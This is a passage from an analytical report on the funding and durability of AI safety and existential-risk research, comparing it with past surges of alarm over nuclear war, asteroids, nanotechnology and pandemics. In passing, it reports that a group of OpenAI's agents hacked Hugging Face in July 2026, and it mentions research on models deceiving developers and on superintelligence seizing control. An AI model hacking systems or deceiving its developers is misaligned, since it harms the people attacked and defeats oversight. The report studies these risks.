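Cambridge has tied its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) more closely to the rest of the university. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) describes how the centre joined two AI research centres in a new institute, which listed 27 academic staff in 2026. The University of Cambridge also offers a master's degree in global risk and resilience, and has advertised for someone to teach on it in *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*. A degree course helps a subject last because students pay fees and the university needs staff to teach them.

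Even so, that assistant professorship was for a fixed term, and so was a research post that the centre advertised in April 2026. The salary for the research post came from a programme of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder. Even the director's post has depended on a donor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, the institute's support paid for a director for five years from July 2023, and Cambridge could not have recruited one without it.

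Ohio State University's *Event Recap* reports that three of the university's academics won $500,000 from Schmidt Sciences for work on AI safety. They already have university jobs, which they would probably keep if the money ended, though they might turn to another subject. A specialist centre keeps researchers on the topic for as long as its grants last, but they might lose their jobs when the grants end.

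It is unclear how much universities spend from their own funds on research into the risks of advanced AI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* tentatively estimates $1 million a year, but its range runs from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much loosely related work is counted. According to the overview, donors such as Open Philanthropy probably pay for most of the academic groups known for AI safety.

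Public money helps, but public funders sometimes withdraw it. According to Times Higher Education's *King’s Brexit thinktank to close after losing funding* (2026), UK in a Changing Europe, a centre at King's College London that explained Brexit to the public, will close at the end of 2026 after 12 years. The leaders of three renowned neuroscience programmes are leaving Cambridge because a funder withdrew its core support, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* (2026). Neuroscience will easily survive this because hundreds of other universities teach it, but a field with only a handful of centres would find it much harder to recover from such a loss.

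Doctoral students are the most likely source of future professors. In 2022 UKRI announced £117 million for centres that would train at least 500 doctoral students in AI, but only one of the themes was "responsible and trustworthy" AI, and perhaps few of the students will work on anything related to extinction. Much of the field's own training happens outside universities. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, had trained more than 4,500 people through online courses by October 2025. It has since made over 1,200 small grants and is building a campus in San Francisco. Such programmes can produce researchers quickly, but they do not create professorships for them.

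### Governments as funders and employers

Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States set up its own institute. Both governments removed the word "safety" from the names in 2025. The political mood had changed enough to end a newspaper's interest, but both governments kept their institutes and changed their emphasis.

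Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government institutes had struggled to keep their staff. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the British institute, now leads Resolution.

Governments also pay for research in universities. Britain's institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, two public research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million for one year of work on subjects such as interpretability and control. This money can pay for experiments, but a doctorate takes several years, so a professor would need other funding before promising a student a place.

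The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit, is an official reference work on the subject. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The field still relies on private donors, though. The report cites research by Epoch AI, which depends heavily on Coefficient's grants.

### The pull of the AI companies

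The advertised Cambridge research post pays at most £46,049 a year, or roughly $60,000. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put typical pay for safety researchers at about $200,000 at Google DeepMind, $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic. These rough estimates are several years old, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Companies also attract senior people from public research. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that the chair of a British public research agency stepped down that September, and that the chair of a parliamentary committee still had questions about conflicts of interest.

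Critics of researchers' move from universities to AI companies worry that universities lose the people who would have supervised the next generation. They also worry that some findings will not reach the public. A professor can publish an embarrassing result without asking anyone, but a company's employee normally needs permission, which the company has most reason to refuse when the findings would hurt its business. If a field's best-informed members all work for AI companies, it might produce good research and still be a poor source of independent advice.

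Universities cannot afford to build the most advanced models, and companies test theirs before anyone outside can use them. A researcher studying whether such a model deceives its developers may therefore learn much faster at a company than at a university. Safety teams at companies have also produced methods that academics now use. OpenAI helped develop training on human feedback, and Anthropic has done much of the work on interpretability.

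The published record gives the critics only limited support so far. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences kept rising until 2026, while companies were hiring heavily. But those counts include papers by company employees and cannot include results that companies chose not to publish.

Independent organisations may offer a middle option between the two. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the attack. Redwood gained access that few professors have, without becoming part of the company. But OpenAI chose whom to ask, and Redwood could afford to be independent largely because of funding from Coefficient, which has since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

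Such organisations also compete with universities for staff. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries to attract the best people, so a young researcher who turns down Anthropic may still leave academia. Competition is strongest for technical AI researchers. AI companies have little need for specialists in nuclear winter, for example, so universities may find it easier to keep researchers who study dangers unrelated to AI, if funding is available.

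## Earlier surges of attention to catastrophe, and what they left behind

Earlier alarms about catastrophe also produced grants, research centres and government offices, and some of these outlasted public interest by decades. The best-known account of how such interest rises and falls is by the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, wanted to explain why Americans had suddenly begun to worry about pollution when the environment had changed much more slowly than their opinion of it. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

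1. Pre-problem: the problem exists, often in its worst form, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a dramatic event frightens the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive and would hurt those who benefit from the present arrangements. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
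4. Gradual decline: some people get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By then the public has usually discovered another problem.
5. Post-problem: the subject gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs did not expect interest to fall all the way back. He thought the agencies and programmes set up during the excitement almost always persist, and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty. But within ten years both the office and its successor had gone. Head Start, a preschool programme the office launched, still exists.

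He expected interest in a problem to fade when most people do not suffer from it themselves, when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it is not exciting, or no longer is. A student guide by Simonpoli (2023) quotes his reason for the last condition, that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment". Extinction from AI meets the first two conditions, since nobody has suffered from it yet, and AI companies and their customers benefit from the technology that might cause it. It does not meet the third, because the prospect is dramatic.

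### Tests of the cycle

Downs based his model on observation rather than measurement. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. This activity had a clear peak decade in nearly every policy area. In 11 of the 12 areas they could compare with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem, it peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the next one.

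Peters and Hogwood also report that activity was on average 66 per cent higher after a peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim that interest leaves something behind. The figure somewhat overstates the support for his claim, because it includes education, although their own table puts its peak in the final decade, and leaves out housing, where activity was about the same before and after. Defence, foreign affairs and welfare were clearly busier after their peaks, but transport was barely busier. Closing an agency also counts as activity, so the figure does not show how many organisations survived.

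Later researchers mostly counted news stories, and found that a subject can go through the cycle more than once. Pollution, Downs's own example, had become a low priority by January 1996, when 12 per cent of Americans named air and water pollution among their main concerns and 47 per cent named crime, according to Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*. Yet Barkemeyer and Holt (2011), in *Media coverage of sustainable development issues*, found a clear upward trend in coverage of sustainability across 112 newspapers worldwide.

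In *Attention to climate change in British newspapers in three attention cycles (1997–2017)*, Saunders, Grasso and Hedges (2018) compared climate coverage with a list of summits and extreme weather that they had drawn up without looking at the news. This avoids finding a peak in coverage first and then searching for an event to explain it. In recent years, the left-leaning Guardian responded to such events much more than the Times, the Telegraph and the Mail did, so an event's effect on coverage depends partly on the newspaper's politics.

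AIDS is harder to explain with Downs's account. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) asked in *AIDS in the 1980s* how a problem can stay in the news for years when critics nearly always describe the media as having a short attention span. During an epidemic, reporters can cover new patients, drugs and political arguments instead of repeating the same story.

### Nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war has risen and fallen several times. The first wave of broad concern after Hiroshima lasted only a few years. Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that it ended when people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

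A longer surge of attention began in 1954, when American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. By 1959 a radioactive form of strontium was appearing in wheat and milk, and 64 per cent of Americans called war, especially nuclear war, the country's most urgent problem. In 1960, Gallup found that 72 per cent favoured a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters.

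The fear then subsided quickly. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. By 1965 only 16 per cent of Americans put war first, and it soon disappeared from the list. The historian Paul Boyer describes the collapse in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 came.

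The danger had not gone away. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, but it now did so underground. Boyer finds the theory that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to think about suggestive but insufficient, because a permanent feature of human psychology cannot explain why interest was high in 1959 and low in 1965. He puts more weight on what changed. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and relations between the superpowers really did improve for a time. The bomb was out of sight, officials promoted a bright future of atomic power, and nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some campaigners were exhausted and others turned to opposing the Vietnam War.

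This sequence does not fit Downs well, because he expected euphoria at the start and here it came at the end, with the treaty. Meyer argues that theories of fatigue and inevitable cycles miss the role of government. In his account, people stop protesting when institutions appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. Boyer's evidence supports this, although the public may also have been tired.

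Alarm returned around 1980 as relations between the superpowers worsened. In late 1983 a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan published the theory of nuclear winter, which held that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause crops to fail around the world. The same autumn, about 100 million Americans watched the television film *The Day After*. But Powell points out in a master's thesis that the public's expectation of nuclear war had already peaked in 1982, so Trippenbach and colleagues may overstate the film's effect on public opinion.

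The priority people gave nuclear war did not follow the same course as their expectation of it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy*, the share of people who named nuclear war as the country's main concern rose from 17 per cent in 1982 to 26 per cent in early 1985, while the share naming unemployment fell from 46 to 24 per cent. A man who presented the results said that "worrying about being vaporized depends on whether your stomach is full or empty". Voters gave AI low priority in June 2026, but that priority might likewise rise if they worried less about the cost of living, even if their opinions of AI stayed the same.

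Government attention lasted longer than public attention. President Kennedy's administration set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, and it kept operating after public attention faded in 1963. It closed in 1999, when the State Department took over its work. Research on nuclear winter faded sooner. The historian Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), describes a controversy that had largely died down by the end of the 1980s, and few scientists returned to the subject until about 2006.

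Public interest in nuclear war fell after the Cold War, but it had fallen more sharply in the 1960s, when both sides were still building up their arsenals. The danger has also shrunk in one respect, since the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Independent research on nuclear policy depended on a few donors. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, which supplied nearly half of American foundation grants on the subject, announced that it would leave the field because it saw no clear route to its goals.

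### Asteroids

Astronomers knew long before 1980 that asteroids could hit the Earth. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk*, an asteroid called Hermes passed at twice the distance of the Moon in 1937, and the geologist Eugene Shoemaker proved in 1960 that impacts had made some of the Earth's craters. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had killed off the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a layer of clay from the time of the extinction with far more iridium than usual. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids.

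Public interest in asteroid and comet impacts came in short bursts. In July 1994 people saw pictures of a comet's fragments hitting Jupiter. In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, but others ruled this out a day later. Two Hollywood films about impacts came out within months. That year NASA promised Congress that it would find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it met the target slightly late.

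Funding for work on near-Earth objects grew slowly at first and then quickly. NASA's inspector general reported that the agency's yearly spending on it rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, to change its orbit, in a mission that cost about $325 million. In a 2023 poll by Pew Research Center, 60 per cent of Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while only 12 per cent said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon. Respondents were considering only NASA's tasks, however, so the poll doesn't show how they would rank asteroid monitoring against other public needs such as health care.

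For almost thirty years after the Alvarez paper, the budget for asteroid defence was only a few million dollars a year, though it is often said to have survived because the task was measurable and cheap. Some of the later increase came when NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid. A clear target helps an agency ask for money, because it can report what share of a catalogue it has completed, but does not guarantee funding. In 2005 Congress set a target of finding 90 per cent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and astronomers had found fewer than half by then. Felicity Mellor argues in *Colliding Worlds* (2007) that the astronomers who publicised the danger also formed links with defence scientists interested in space weapons. If so, asteroid research had political allies for reasons that had little to do with the size of the risk.

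### Nanotechnology

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves, letting a small group cause destruction that had once required a state. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Readers mostly remembered "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that consume all life as they multiply. The engineer Eric Drexler had described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

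This alarm hardly reached the general public. Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed Americans in 2004 and found that more than 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Specialists in existential risk stayed worried longer. At the Future of Humanity Institute's conference in 2008, participants in an informal survey gave nanotechnology weapons a median 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, the same as superintelligent AI.

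The fear faded partly for reasons other than the usual explanation, that the feared machines never appeared, since they did not exist in 2000 either. The historian Patrick McCray, in *The Visioneers* (2013), shows that scientists and officials who wanted public money for nanotechnology distanced themselves from Drexler's ideas. In 2003 the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were physically impossible and accused him of frightening children. The following year Britain's Royal Society found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and recommended research on whether tiny manufactured particles are toxic.

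The concern that lasted was about that more ordinary danger. The American government's nanotechnology programme, which President Clinton had announced three months before Joy's essay, now spends about $2 billion a year, a small part of it on health and environmental research. Two university centres that the National Science Foundation set up in 2005 to study nanotechnology's effects on society lost their grants after about a decade. Drexler later moved to the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote about AI.

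### Pandemics

Of these dangers, only Covid-19 became a worldwide disaster during the surge of attention. In April 2020, 45 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the virus was the country's most important problem. By mid-2022 hardly anyone did, though it was still killing thousands of Americans a month. Interest could fade even sooner where the virus did less harm. In New Zealand, Pundit's *Up and Down with COVID-19* noted that after an election, political debate moved quickly to the shortage of affordable housing.

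Researchers responded to Covid-19 on a huge scale. Work on existential risk fell in 2020, and so did work on other subjects. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the life sciences in which papers on Covid-19 rose rapidly that year while every other topic declined.

Governments created institutions but spent much less than their advisers had asked for. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, with early pledges of under $2 billion, although experts had put the shortfall at about $10 billion a year. President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years and did not get it. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but it had almost no staff by mid-2025. That August, the Trump administration cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement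 without the United States, but postponed the hardest question, how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them.

The influenza of 1918 killed about 675,000 Americans, yet Alfred Crosby titled his history of it *America's Forgotten Pandemic*. After SARS in 2003, however, countries agreed on stricter rules for reporting disease, and after the Ebola epidemic of 2014, governments and foundations set up a coalition to develop vaccines in advance. Both the rules and the coalition were in place when Covid-19 arrived.

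### What survived

| Surge | What set it off | Strongest public interest | Left in research | Left in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Fallout from 1954 | About nine years | Arms-control studies | Test ban, arms control agency |
| Nuclear war in the 1980s | Worsening superpower relations | Several years | Nuclear winter, nearly dormant until about 2006 | Further arms-control treaties |
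| Asteroids | Dinosaur theory, 1980; comet impact, 1994 | Bursts of days or months | Continuous searches | Planetary defence office |
| Nanotechnology | Joy's essay, 2000 | About four years, mostly among specialists | Studies of toxic particles | Rules on nanomaterials |
| Pandemics | Covid-19 | About two years | A vast literature on one virus | A fund and an unfinished agreement |

Some work survived each surge, as Downs predicted, but it usually dealt with a milder version of the danger. Nanotechnology researchers study toxic particles instead of grey goo, and most spending after Covid-19 went on outbreaks like the last one, not on a disease that might kill nearly everyone. Nuclear winter was neglected for years while diplomats continued to negotiate over missiles. Such work gives an office daily tasks and produces results that its funders can check.

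Asteroids are an exception because the worst ones are the easiest to find. A rock ten kilometres wide reflects far more light than one the size of a house, so astronomers could start with the objects that threaten civilisation. AI researchers are in the opposite position. They can measure whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, but it is much harder to test whether a future superintelligence would seize control. Conference papers on AI safety already lean toward problems that are easier to measure, and few are about deception or loss of control.

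### How AI compares

AI is much better placed than the earlier subjects to keep public attention because the technology keeps changing and people use it every day. Missiles sat out of sight in silos, and grey goo never existed. A new AI model appears every few months and gives reporters something new to write about, much as AIDS did. But this does not automatically renew the fear, as the dip in the polls up to the end of 2024 showed.

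Daily use may also make AI seem less frightening. Boyer quotes a journalist who wrote in 1966 that "Familiarity takes the sting out of practically anything, even Armageddon". He also argues that hopes for cheap atomic power helped people forget about atomic weapons. The useful and feared forms of AI are much more alike than a power station and a bomb, so people who use chatbots for everyday tasks such as tax returns may find it hard to believe that later systems could kill everyone.

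In the nanotechnology case, leading chemists told the public that grey goo was impossible, whereas some of the best-known AI researchers say that extinction is a real possibility. The AI case is closer to 1945, when people who had built the bomb warned about it. Meyer finds that movements against nuclear weapons usually grew when experts disagreed and those losing the argument appealed to the public. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the support from his colleagues fit that pattern well.

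According to the same theory, a treaty or a safety agreement between companies and governments could end the alarm by reassuring people, as the test ban did, without making AI much safer. Rivalry with China could do the same if Americans came to fear losing the race more than they feared the technology, just as fear of the Soviet Union displaced fear of the bomb in the late 1940s.

Attention to AI could also divide along political lines. If conservative newspapers came to treat AI catastrophe as a liberal cause, they might stop responding to new warnings, as right-leaning British papers largely did with climate change, and only part of the public would still follow the subject. Warnings of extinction may also be hard to keep in the news. The geographer Mike Hulme, who objects to such language about the climate, argues in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* that the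 "doomist" version of the story that spread between 2019 and 2021 is hard to sustain as news. Some AI warnings also come with a date. If 2030 passes without a disaster, many people will conclude that Coxon was wrong about everything, although he said only that AI could kill everyone by then.

### How much four cases can show

All four subjects left lasting institutions behind, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds for the view that such surges usually do. If each surge had a 47 per cent chance of leaving lasting institutions, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all four did. The record is therefore compatible with a true rate slightly under one half.

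The cases are also not independent. Research on nuclear winter drew partly on the Alvarez theory, which had led scientists to calculate how dust in the atmosphere would cool the Earth, and the end of the Cold War affected both nuclear and asteroid research. People are also more likely to remember alarms that left something behind. In 2008, newspapers reported fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the planet. The fears largely disappeared once the machine was running, and no field of research grew out of them. With that case included, four of the five alarms left something behind.

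Why one subject did better than another is even less certain. Asteroid research had a measurable target, low costs, friendly astronomers, military allies and almost no opponents, but four cases are far too few to tell which of these mattered. The cases give some reason to expect that some AI safety work will survive a loss of public interest, but they don't show whether what survives will be as large as the arms control agency or as small as a few laboratories testing particles.
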